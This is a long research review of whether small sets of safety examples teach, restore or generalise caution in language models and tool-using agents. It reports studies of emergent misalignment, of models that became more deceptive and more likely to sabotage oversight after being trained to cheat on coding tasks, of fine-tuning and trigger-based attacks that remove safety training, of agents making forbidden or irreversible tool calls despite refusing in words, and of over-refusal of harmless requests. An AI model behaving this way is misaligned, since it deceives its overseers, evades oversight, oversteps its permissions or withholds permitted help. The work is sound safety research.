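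For most pairs of subjects, five models of different sizes and families showed nearly the same relationship between how well they learned the behaviour in the original subject and how much it spread to the other. Changing the learning rate or the length of training generally made the behaviour spread further only if the model also learned it better in the original subject. If caution spreads in the same way, extra examples of deletions would help with other hazards mainly by making the agent more reliable about deletions, and would stop helping once it had fully learned to be careful with them.

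The slope varies, however, with the behaviour and the layers trained. For unsafe advice, the slope from medical questions to home repairs was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. For sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, it was near 1 in both cases. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test caution, and its slope is hard to guess because these two behaviours differed.

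An overall rate can also hide which behaviours have spread. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. An agent's average safety score could likewise improve while the agent remained willing to take one kind of severe action.

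### Whether good behaviour spreads as easily

If narrow training can make a model broadly harmful, it might also make one broadly safe. The good-advice datasets in the experiments above don't settle this, because they served as controls and the models were mostly aligned already. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on Wang and colleagues' test before training, so correct car advice could hardly improve it. Domingues and colleagues also found almost no misalignment after training on good examples, so the examples did no harm, but this doesn't show that they made the models safer.

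A small number of good examples can also repair a misaligned model, but they may not remove the habit that caused the problem. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. Misalignment almost vanished after 120 to 200 examples (they give both figures). Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another subject had mostly removed the broader misalignment but not the original bad habit. An agent could similarly become more careful in general but keep the particular habit that destroys data.

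Askin and colleagues also found that repair worked from almost anywhere on their grid, although misalignment had spread unevenly. This could mean good behaviour spreads more easily than bad. But these models had been aligned until shortly before, and returning to a recent state may be easier than learning something new.

Some quick repairs may also be artefacts of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign a model, which then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

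In the most direct test, Del Pinal and colleagues started with a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that they had trained only to be helpful. It gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests. They then trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. The safe responses followed one of four written sets of principles, based on good character, good consequences, moral duty or service to humans.

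In the broad version, the 500 safe responses covered many kinds of harm. In the narrow versions, they covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Del Pinal and colleagues removed anything about weapons from the harassment examples and anything about misinformation from the illegal-act examples, so that they could test the models on a kind of harm absent from training. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to harmful answers:

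| Principles | Mixed examples, all requests | Harassment examples, all requests | Harassment examples, chemical and biological requests | Illegal-act examples, all requests | Illegal-act examples, misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Good character | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Good consequences | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
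| Moral duty | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Service to humans | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |

Safe behaviour clearly spread to other topics, as examples about harassment more than halved harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers. But the choice of examples made a large difference even when their number stayed the same. Mixed examples worked best overall, and examples about illegal acts worked better than those about harassment under every set of principles.

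The narrow examples also seemed to change the models' broader moral views. The model's answers fit duty-based ethics on 63% of test statements before safety training, and on 96% after training on harassment examples written from that perspective. This fits the idea that training selects a whole outlook, though some of the effect could come from learned vocabulary. For instance, the trained model called honesty an "inviolable obligation", and the written principles refer to people's "inviolable moral standing".

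The experiment is limited as evidence about caution in two ways. First, its safety test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Second, the task was always to respond safely to a harmful request, and only the subject changed. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily across subjects than across tasks.

Other results suggest that good examples don't improve alignment as reliably as bad examples damage it. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated answers also caused it, to a lesser degree. Good answers to ordinary questions can therefore weaken a model's alignment if they don't also demonstrate safety. Good examples also don't necessarily protect a model from later bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining*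 (2026) found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment at first, but the models could still develop emergent misalignment.

None of these studies tested severe agent actions. They measured what models wrote in reply to questions, so any conclusion about agents deleting data is an inference. The standard for success is also higher for avoiding catastrophes. Emergent misalignment counts as broad because about a fifth of unrelated answers became harmful, but an agent that learned to avoid only a fifth of unseen disasters would still be dangerous. Even after the best narrow training in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, 9.5% of requests still got harmful answers.

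Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, which was the closest their work came to agents. The models didn't become misaligned on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

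## The case that few examples suffice: safety taught or restored with small datasets

Narrow training can affect a model's behavior beyond the training task, but the experiments on emergent misalignment don't show how many safety examples a model needs. Several groups have measured this by adding a known number of safety examples to a model's training data and then counting its harmful answers. Most tested chat models rather than agents, and for chat models safety means refusing harmful requests.

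The number of examples that sufficed ranges from one to several hundred, largely because the studies started from different models. In this section, "teaching" means training safe behaviour into a model that doesn't yet have it. "Restoring" means bringing back safe behaviour that later training suppressed. "Retaining" means keeping safe behaviour while the model learns something else.

### Teaching with a few hundred examples

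In 2023, many open models would follow almost any instruction. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried to change this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by fine-tuning base models, which have only been pretrained, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

With no safety examples, one model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harm began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, though large numbers of safety examples made the models refuse some harmless requests.

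Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the curve in finer steps. They again mixed examples from the same safety collection into 20,000 ordinary instructions, and trained Llama 2 7B, apparently the base version. In the table, the harm score is a rating of the model's answers to harmful prompts, from 0 (harmless) to 4. Attack success is the percentage of unsafe answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The selected examples are all refusals of harmful instructions, spread evenly over categories of harm.

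| Safety examples | Harm score, random examples | Harm score, selected examples | Attack success, random examples | Attack success, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

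The first 50 random examples lowered the harm score by only 9%, while the next 200 more than halved it. If agents learn at a similar rate, five examples would do almost nothing. Going from 500 examples to 1,000 also helped little, lowering attack success by less than two percentage points.

Choosing the examples carefully helped somewhat. Pham and colleagues first sorted the candidate examples by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused it. Fifty refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm more than fifty examples of any other type, including safe answers that cooperated with a harmful instruction. Combining refusals with even coverage of the categories worked better still. Interpolating from the table suggests that 150 selected examples did about as well as 200 random ones on both measures. But the categories came from prior work that also supplied the main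 test prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well refusals carry over to a kind of harm missing from training.

When Bianchi and colleagues asked their models whether they agreed with hateful claims, the models tended to disagree, including the one trained without safety examples. But that model complied when told to write an argument for the same claims. This suggests that it could already recognise harm and mainly needed to learn to refuse, which could explain why a few hundred examples were enough. The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

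### Teaching refusal in words and testing it on tool calls

For agents, the relevant behaviour is how the model uses its tools. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training on refusals that involve no tools can change that behaviour. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests answered with plain-text refusals, drawn from just eight short replies, and 80 harmless requests answered normally. They then gave each model a tool that fetches web pages and 296 harmful requests that were not in the training data, each with the address of a useful page.

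Before training, all three models called the tool on at least 70% of harmful requests. Afterward, that rate fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still made 95–99% of the harmless calls. A small set of refusals can therefore affect actions that are not mentioned in the training data, which gives some support to the view that few examples suffice.

The other four models are harder to interpret. One lost almost a fifth of its harmless calls, two stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues ran one training recipe once per model, so they treat the result as a pilot. I would class it as safety taught rather than restored, though these instruction-tuned models could already refuse in words.

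Before this training, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so a written refusal didn't guarantee that a model would avoid the call. The tool only reads pages, so none of the calls could destroy anything.

### Restoring safety with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data, which can remove the model's safety training. They damaged five safety-trained models in this way, then repaired each with a single example of a refusal, except for GPT-4.1, which needed ten because OpenAI's service accepts no fewer.

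To find the best refusal, they collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse each one. They then searched for the example s that minimizes

KL(π_original ‖ π_s) on harmful requests + KL(π_damaged ‖ π_s) on ordinary tasks

Here π_s is the damaged model after training on s, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The full formula also has a term that stabilizes the search. The repaired model should therefore treat harmful requests as the original model did, while keeping the skills the customer's data taught it. The search picked a question about bypassing security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. Training made ten passes over this one example and took a minute or two.

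The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (ten refusals) | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

The repair also worked against stronger attacks on the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen models. It worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. It also worked when the damaging data described the model as an "absolutely obedient agent", and when the data trained it to misbehave only after a trigger. In one test, the attacker anticipated the repair and included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer, but this made no difference. When the customer's data was harmless,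 the repair lowered the score on the customer's task by at most 0.3 points.

Even the least effective example, a refusal about malware, cut the damaged Llama 2 model's harmful answers from 95.2% to 16.4% across all kinds of request. A refusal about illegal activity cut them to 0.6%, and two of three very general refusals cut them to zero. Adding more examples improved safety little and made the models worse at their tasks.

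### Why one refusal can stand in for many

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the gradient of the safety example. In each layer, the gradient is a large matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The share of the gradient's energy in the strongest k directions is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (the sum of σ² over all directions)

For Llama 3.1, the 20 strongest directions of the gradient held 92% of its energy, so the gradient is called low-rank. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because the gradient from one short text can't have more independent directions than the text has tokens.

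A more informative test compared the gradient of one general refusal with the average gradient over the whole candidate set. The overlap between their main directions was 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that they coincide. Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same way, so one refusal provides most of the update that 256 would. Moving the damaged weights along only 20 of these directions also restored safety.

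They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps grows with the effective number of directions, not with the model's size. This is consistent with their finding that Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the theorem is about how quickly a model fits its training example, so it doesn't show how well the model generalizes from that example.

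Agents may not benefit from the same overlap. Refusals are similar whatever the request, so a model can give nearly the same reply to questions about malware and fraud. The action that would avert a severe mistake varies much more. An agent might need to look for a backup, ask a colleague or save its work to a new branch, and the gradients for these actions could overlap much less.

### Whether the example teaches anything

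The main objection to the one-example result is that the models had already learned to be safe. Their developers had given them large-scale safety training, and a few harmful examples had suppressed its effects. A single refusal may be enough to restore safe behavior but far too little to teach it from scratch.

The results support this objection. The same refusal left Llama 3.1 at 0% and Mistral at 16.4%, and the models rank in the same order after repair as they did before the damage. The earlier training must therefore have mostly determined the final level, though the example may have added a little, since Mistral finished about seven points below where it started. The selection method also uses the original safe model as its target, which a developer teaching a new disposition would not have.

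One alternative example paired the harmful request "Tell me something bad" with a reply that the assistant didn't understand the question. This example contains almost no information about what is harmful or why, yet it brought both Llama models back to 0%, so the knowledge of which requests to refuse must already have been in the models.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for that knowledge inside a damaged model. They found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They then converted the activity at each layer into scores for words, and compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. The damaged model still had a signal to refuse, with the refusal score rising through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went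 higher.

Guo and colleagues also halved the rate of harmful answers, without any training, by starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase. This is weaker evidence that safety survived, because a model with no safety training might also continue a refusal already begun. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) offers a better test in reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. Removing the neurons responsible for abilities such as reasoning made the model safer without adding any weights that could have supplied the safe behaviour.

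Training a base model on one refusal with the same recipe would test the objection directly, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this. The closest available comparison is the experiment by Pham and colleagues, in which 50 random examples barely changed Llama 2. Those examples were mixed with 20,000 others, though, whereas the single refusal was the only training example for ten passes. This dilution could explain some of the difference between one example and several hundred.

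### Retaining safety during later training

Pham and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they gave the same treatment to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. The instruction-tuned model already had safety training to retain. With 100 random safety examples mixed into the ordinary instructions, the base model's harm score was 1.80 and the instruction-tuned model's was 0.83. The instruction-tuned model did better with 50 examples (1.28) than the base model with 100.

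Part of that gap probably existed before either model saw a safety example, but the paper reports no scores from before that training. Comparing each model's scores at 50 and 100 examples avoids this problem. The increase lowered the score by 14% in the base model and 35% in the instruction-tuned one, so the same examples had a larger proportional effect on the instruction-tuned model, which had something to retain. This advantage is less certain when measured in points, because with selected examples the two models' scores fell by almost the same amount.

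In agents, safe behaviour may survive later training even without further safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested agents on ToolEmu, which has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important. Agents are scored from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness.

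Plaut trained four open models with DPO on pairs of recorded runs, first preferring the safer run and then the more helpful one. To measure how much safety survived, he compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

On average, 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after later helpfulness training, with individual models ranging from 64% to about 100%. To illustrate with made-up scores, if a model scored 1.0 after helpfulness training only and 2.5 after safety training only, 84% persistence would mean a score of 2.26 after both stages. When the order was reversed, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived later safety training.

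This contrasts with the chat models that lost their safety after 100 harmless examples, and with the clinical agent that asked fewer questions after reinforcement learning. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap in agent tasks. An agent that notices a missing detail and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training creates little pressure to change that behavior. He also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective.

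The models' starting point matters as much as the persistence. All four had already been through their developers' safety training, yet they scored poorly on safety as agents. They tended to act at the first opportunity, and one guessed a patient's new dose of medication when the request didn't give it. After Plaut's safety training, the same model asked for the dose. Chat training had apparently not given these agents a cautious disposition that a single example could easily restore, and Plaut used thousands of preference pairs to teach them caution. However, those pairs came from only 72 tasks, and the safer behaviour carried over to the other 72. A small number of situations may therefore be enough to teach caution, provided each is covered by many examples.

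## The case that agents learn the surface of the examples

Plaut's agents became more careful in situations outside their training, but they learned from thousands of comparisons. A handful of examples may not require a model to learn what made them dangerous. Suppose the five penalized deletions are the only training runs that used `rm -rf`. The model could then avoid every penalty by never writing `rm -rf`, and that string is much easier to detect than permanent data loss.

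This can happen even if the model is able to detect the real danger. Say that two internal features are active in every penalized run: the command's name, with strength 3, and the prospect of permanent loss, with strength 1. The log-odds that the agent holds back are

3w₁ + 1w₂

where both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so w₁ stays three times as large as w₂, and the name contributes nine times as much to the total as the danger does. Once training has raised the total to 5, the agent behaves as follows:

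| Situation | Log-odds of holding back | Probability of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Any, before training | 0 | 50% |
| Destroying files with `rm -rf` | 4.5 + 0.5 | 99.3% |
| Destroying the same files with another command | 0.5 | 62% |
| Using `rm -rf` harmlessly | 4.5 | 98.9% |

More examples of the same kind barely help, because they keep the nine-to-one ratio. The agent also learns less from each new one, because each training step is proportional to the remaining error, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. That leaves little signal for learning about the danger, which researchers call gradient starvation. If the agent is trained with penalties, the signal can stop altogether, since an agent that no longer uses the command no longer gets penalized.

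*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to refuse harmful requests. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly while the model came to depend on the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message. Over the next 60 steps, this dependence shrank, but the model refused more and more harmless requests, which suggests it was now reacting to alarming words. After that, the reward was near its maximum and the training signal was very weak.

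They also removed the template from test prompts without changing the requests. The share of harmful requests from real conversations that one 14-billion-parameter model handled safely fell from 98.9% to 83.2%. But the template accounts for only part of what the models learned. Without it, averaged over three test sets, the 14-billion-parameter model kept about two thirds of the safety it had gained from training, and a 7-billion-parameter model kept about 90%.

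How far a lesson spreads may also depend on whether an easy cue is present. In a controlled test, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained change in behaviour stayed mostly local when a surface cue could account for it, and spread much further when no such cue could.

### Learning a fixed refusal

A model might learn to refuse without learning much about the requests it refuses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a model on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, using three kinds of answer to the harmful ones: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence that was fluent but unrelated, and a safe response written for each request. It then measured how closely the model's answers matched the wording of the training answers.

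The model learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast, matching each almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps, including on harmful requests that were not in the training data. Understanding why a request is dangerous can't help a model learn an unrelated sentence, because it only has to learn one string of words and when to produce it. Since the model learned the refusal just as quickly, it probably learned it the same way, as a response that doesn't depend on what the request says.

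Zhang and colleagues also used four harmful prompts to compare the gradients that each kind of answer produced in the model's output layer. The gradient's size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, but only 7.3 for the responses written for each request. Both fixed answers therefore pushed the model strongly away from what it would otherwise have written. Their gradients were less similar in direction than in size, with a cosine similarity of 0.30.

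The experiment shows that the content of a response can be independent of the request, but whether the model gives that response may still depend on the request. The model gave the fixed answer to harmful requests it had never seen, and because the training data also contained harmless requests, it presumably had some way of telling the two apart. A model can therefore learn a shallow response and still generalize well about when to give it. This is less useful to an agent than to a chatbot, because no single stock response prevents every kind of data loss.

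Stock refusals may also be easier to lose. In a second experiment, three models learned from 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones, then trained on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer before and after this later training:

| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Request-specific responses, before | Request-specific responses, after |
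|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Request-specific responses left every model 16 to 19 points safer at the end. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better retention, but only Llama's results clearly support that. Llama's advantage grew from 7 points to 19, while Mistral's grew by 3 points and Qwen's shrank. Mistral and Qwen ended up safer mainly because they had learned more safety initially.

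### Changing the cue but not the harm

If a model has learned a surface cue, changing the cue should undo the lesson even when the harm stays the same. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, tested this with Janus-Pro, a model that produces both text and images, using pictures of feet as a stand-in for forbidden content. They first taught the model to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a rarely used expression. They then trained it to refuse requests for feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept other requests.

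The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. For a coding agent, the rare expression would correspond to something like a company script called `tidy` that deletes the same folders as `rm -rf`.

However, Janus-Pro may have drawn feet from the expression without connecting it to the word it had learned to refuse. In other experiments by Aerni and colleagues, models learned to draw colours and shapes from made-up names, but often did little better than chance when asked in writing what those names meant. If Janus-Pro failed to recognise the expression in this way, its behaviour would be weak evidence about a coding agent that has learned exactly what `find -delete` does. Refusal rates also varied widely between the three training runs, though the rare expression always drew fewer refusals.

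Safety guard models, which are classifiers that check other models' answers for harmful content, provide clearer evidence of a learned cue. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that a popular dataset for training these guards contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. They then added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and changed nothing else. The guard trained on this dataset switched its verdict from harmful to harmless for up to 37.7% of these answers. Control sentences, such as one about the capital of France, switched the verdict for only 0.7%.

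More than ten thousand training examples didn't prevent this error, because none of them paired a refusal with harmful content. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers were wrong only about 5% of the time, close to their error rates with the control sentences. For the deletion example, this suggests that adding a few harmless uses of `rm -rf` and a few losses caused by other commands could help more than adding many more copies of the same accident.

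### From refusing in chat to refraining from a tool call

Much safety training teaches models to refuse in conversation. If a model learns to associate refusal with conversation, giving it tools could make it refuse less reliably. Kovalenko and Redchych found a related failure when a model moved from one set of tools to another. It had learned to ask before taking irreversible steps in an office, but it stopped asking in a shop.

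Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on requests for sensitive data. All six sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each call was authorized. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message after all tool calls, so in some cases the model may have fetched the data and then declined to share it. That might still protect someone's privacy, but refusing after deleting files would not restore them.

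*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two settings more directly. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. They come in groups of three that present the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that pressures the model to comply. Half of the requests are harmful. A program checks the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or bypassing a required approval.

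They count only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and report how many led to a forbidden call once it had tools:

gap = requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call with tools / requests refused in chat

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap with ordinary wording | Gap under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
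| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The largest gap, 66%, occurred in one model under pressure, but all five models had a gap with ordinary wording too. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, yet Qwen's gap was more than twice Llama's. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were forbidden, so its small gap doesn't necessarily mean that it was careful.

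The prompts in this benchmark also name specific tools when tools are available, so the wording changes along with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by giving eight models the same harmful requests under several conditions. Telling a model that it was an agent had no consistent effect. Showing it the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in prose, and telling it to call them lowered refusals further. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat, 40–55% when it could see the tools and 10% when told to use them. Across the eight models, the total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

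Even the format of the tool descriptions matters. Agents usually receive these in JSON, a structured format with brackets and labelled fields. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but 3% as an agent. They looked for the cause in the model's refusal signal, which they obtained by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless requests from that on harmful ones. They measured how often the signal was stronger for a randomly chosen harmful request than for a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation:

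| What the model received | Separation of harmful from harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 |
| Agent instructions and tools described in JSON | 0.740 |
| The same, with the tools described in plain text | 0.885 |
| The same, in JSON but with made-up words for names and descriptions | 0.776 |

Rewriting the tool descriptions in plain text restored most of the signal, while keeping the JSON format but removing the meaning restored little of it. A description's format doesn't affect how much harm the tool can do, so this result supports the view that refusal depends on surface features. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use repeatedly pairs JSON descriptions with taking action, which makes the format a cue to act.

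### Recognizing harm without acting on it

One reply is that these models know the requests are harmful but don't connect that knowledge to their tool calls. If so, their understanding of harm may be quite general, and safety training has failed to link it to action. In many of the cases Gupta and colleagues counted, the model had refused essentially the same request in chat, so it could recognise the harm there.

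Internal measurements support this too. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how models' internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests in chat, then tested whether the same difference separated the requests when tools were present. It did in all eight models, with separation scores of 0.76 to 0.91. They then compared requests at the same strength of this harm signal and found that models needed a stronger signal to refuse with tools than in chat. Among the third of harmful requests with the weakest signal, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

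This is the best evidence for a missing link, but being able to read information about harm from the model's internal activity doesn't prove that the model used that information when it chose an action. Passing the identification test by Tang, Li and colleagues would be stronger evidence of recognition.

Gupta and colleagues found that the signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and that a weaker signal predicted forbidden calls in all five. To test whether the weak signal caused these calls, they reset it to its chat level while the models had tools. If it were the whole cause, the reset should have prevented most of the forbidden calls. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but only 13–34% in the other four models. The models mostly made no call in place of the prevented ones, and 80–96% of the calls they still made were forbidden. The signal therefore seems to affect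 whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Strengthening it in a coding agent might stop some deletions but wouldn't teach the agent to make a backup first.

Presenting tool descriptions in JSON also impairs the models' recognition of harm. Pan and colleagues had four models judge whether each request was safe before acting on it. The models refused 45.0% of harmful requests on average when they saw the tool descriptions in JSON during this judgment, and 70.6% when they saw the same descriptions in plain text. A failure to act on their judgments therefore can't explain the whole gap.

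The two diagnoses can also overlap. Training on chat refusals might teach an agent to refuse what it recognizes as harmful only when the input looks like a conversation. The agent's knowledge of harm would then be general, but whether it refused would depend on a surface feature of the input. This explanation fits the results from both Rodríguez and Pan better than a memorized list of forbidden phrases would.

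They suggest different remedies, however. If an agent has memorized a cue, it needs examples in which the cue or the danger appears without the other, such as the harmless uses of `rm -rf` above. If the link is missing, relatively few examples may be enough to supply it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy's result with plain-text refusals offers some support for this, though it was clear in only three of their seven models.

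Nobody has established which stage of training causes the gap between how models behave in chat and how they behave when using tools, but training on agent tasks is one candidate. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that such training made safety-trained models more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. Developers may therefore weaken the effect of safety training on agents' actions while making agents more capable, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

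Agents can also learn more than the surface of penalized actions. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated workflows in which breaking a stated rule earned extra reward, for example by using more of an outside service than the user had authorized. One version received only the reward for its work. The other also received a penalty of 1 if it broke a rule at any point in the run. Neither saw demonstrations of completing the work within the rules.

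Training with a simple penalty also improved how well the agent followed rules in new situations. Shen tested both versions on 32 new tasks of a different kind, in which the requirements for evidence changed along the way. Both completed all of the work, but the version trained with penalties on resource limits finished 89.1% of its attempts without breaking a rule, compared with 53.1% for the version trained without them. The penalized agent also adjusted when it was allowed to use more resources, so it hadn't just learned to avoid a particular tool.

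This is strong evidence against the claim that penalties can only teach surface cues, but it doesn't show that five penalties would be enough. Shen applied the penalty throughout training, so the agent had many chances to learn from it. The instructions also stated the rules, whereas a user who asks an agent to free disk space rarely lists the files it must keep.

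## The case that safe behaviour transfers worse than skill

Shen's penalized agent kept both its skill and its restraint in new tasks, but other agents have kept only the skill. Kovalenko and Redchych's office demonstrations, for example, made their model better at tasks in an unfamiliar shop but also more likely to take irreversible steps there without asking. Some researchers think this pattern is common and that safe behaviour is harder to generalize than skill. If they are right, an agent's competence at unfamiliar work is not evidence that its safety training has carried over.

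### Lava in new mazes

Early evidence comes from agents much simpler than language models. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained from scratch in gridworlds, which are small mazes of square cells. Each 5×5 grid had walls, a goal and one cell of lava, and the agent had to uncover the map as it moved. Stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each possible move and take the move with the highest estimate.

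After training on 1,000 grids, the agents were nearly perfect on those grids but still sometimes walked into lava in new ones. This is a much easier test than going from deleted files to dropped database tables, because the hazard stayed the same and only the layout changed.

Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an ensemble of nine networks whose estimates they averaged, so that a single network's overestimate of the value of moving into lava would count for less. The other was a "blocker", a separate classifier that vetoed any move it gave more than a 50% probability of being catastrophic. Catastrophes became significantly rarer but didn't disappear. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group's own account of the work, reports that these remedies didn't reduce the share of grids solved.

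The ensemble was less useful in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent jumps past hazards to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, and averaging their choices did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A jump into lava takes about five steps, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. OATML suspects that averaging made the agents' actions inconsistent from one step to the next, which can ruin a jump but matters little in a grid.

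Disagreement between the five agents helped predict catastrophes, so a system could use it to decide when to call a human. It helped most in predicting catastrophes one step ahead, after training on only 10 levels. Predictions ten steps ahead were much less accurate. But a warning one step before landing comes too late for a jumping agent. A coding agent that has switched off its backups is in a similar position, because it makes the dangerous decision well before the loss.

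These results show that an agent can be perfectly safe in training and still be unsafe elsewhere. They don't establish that safety transfers worse than skill, because OATML counts a grid as solved only if the agent reaches the goal without touching lava, so every catastrophe is also a failure at the task.

### Skill without the intended goal

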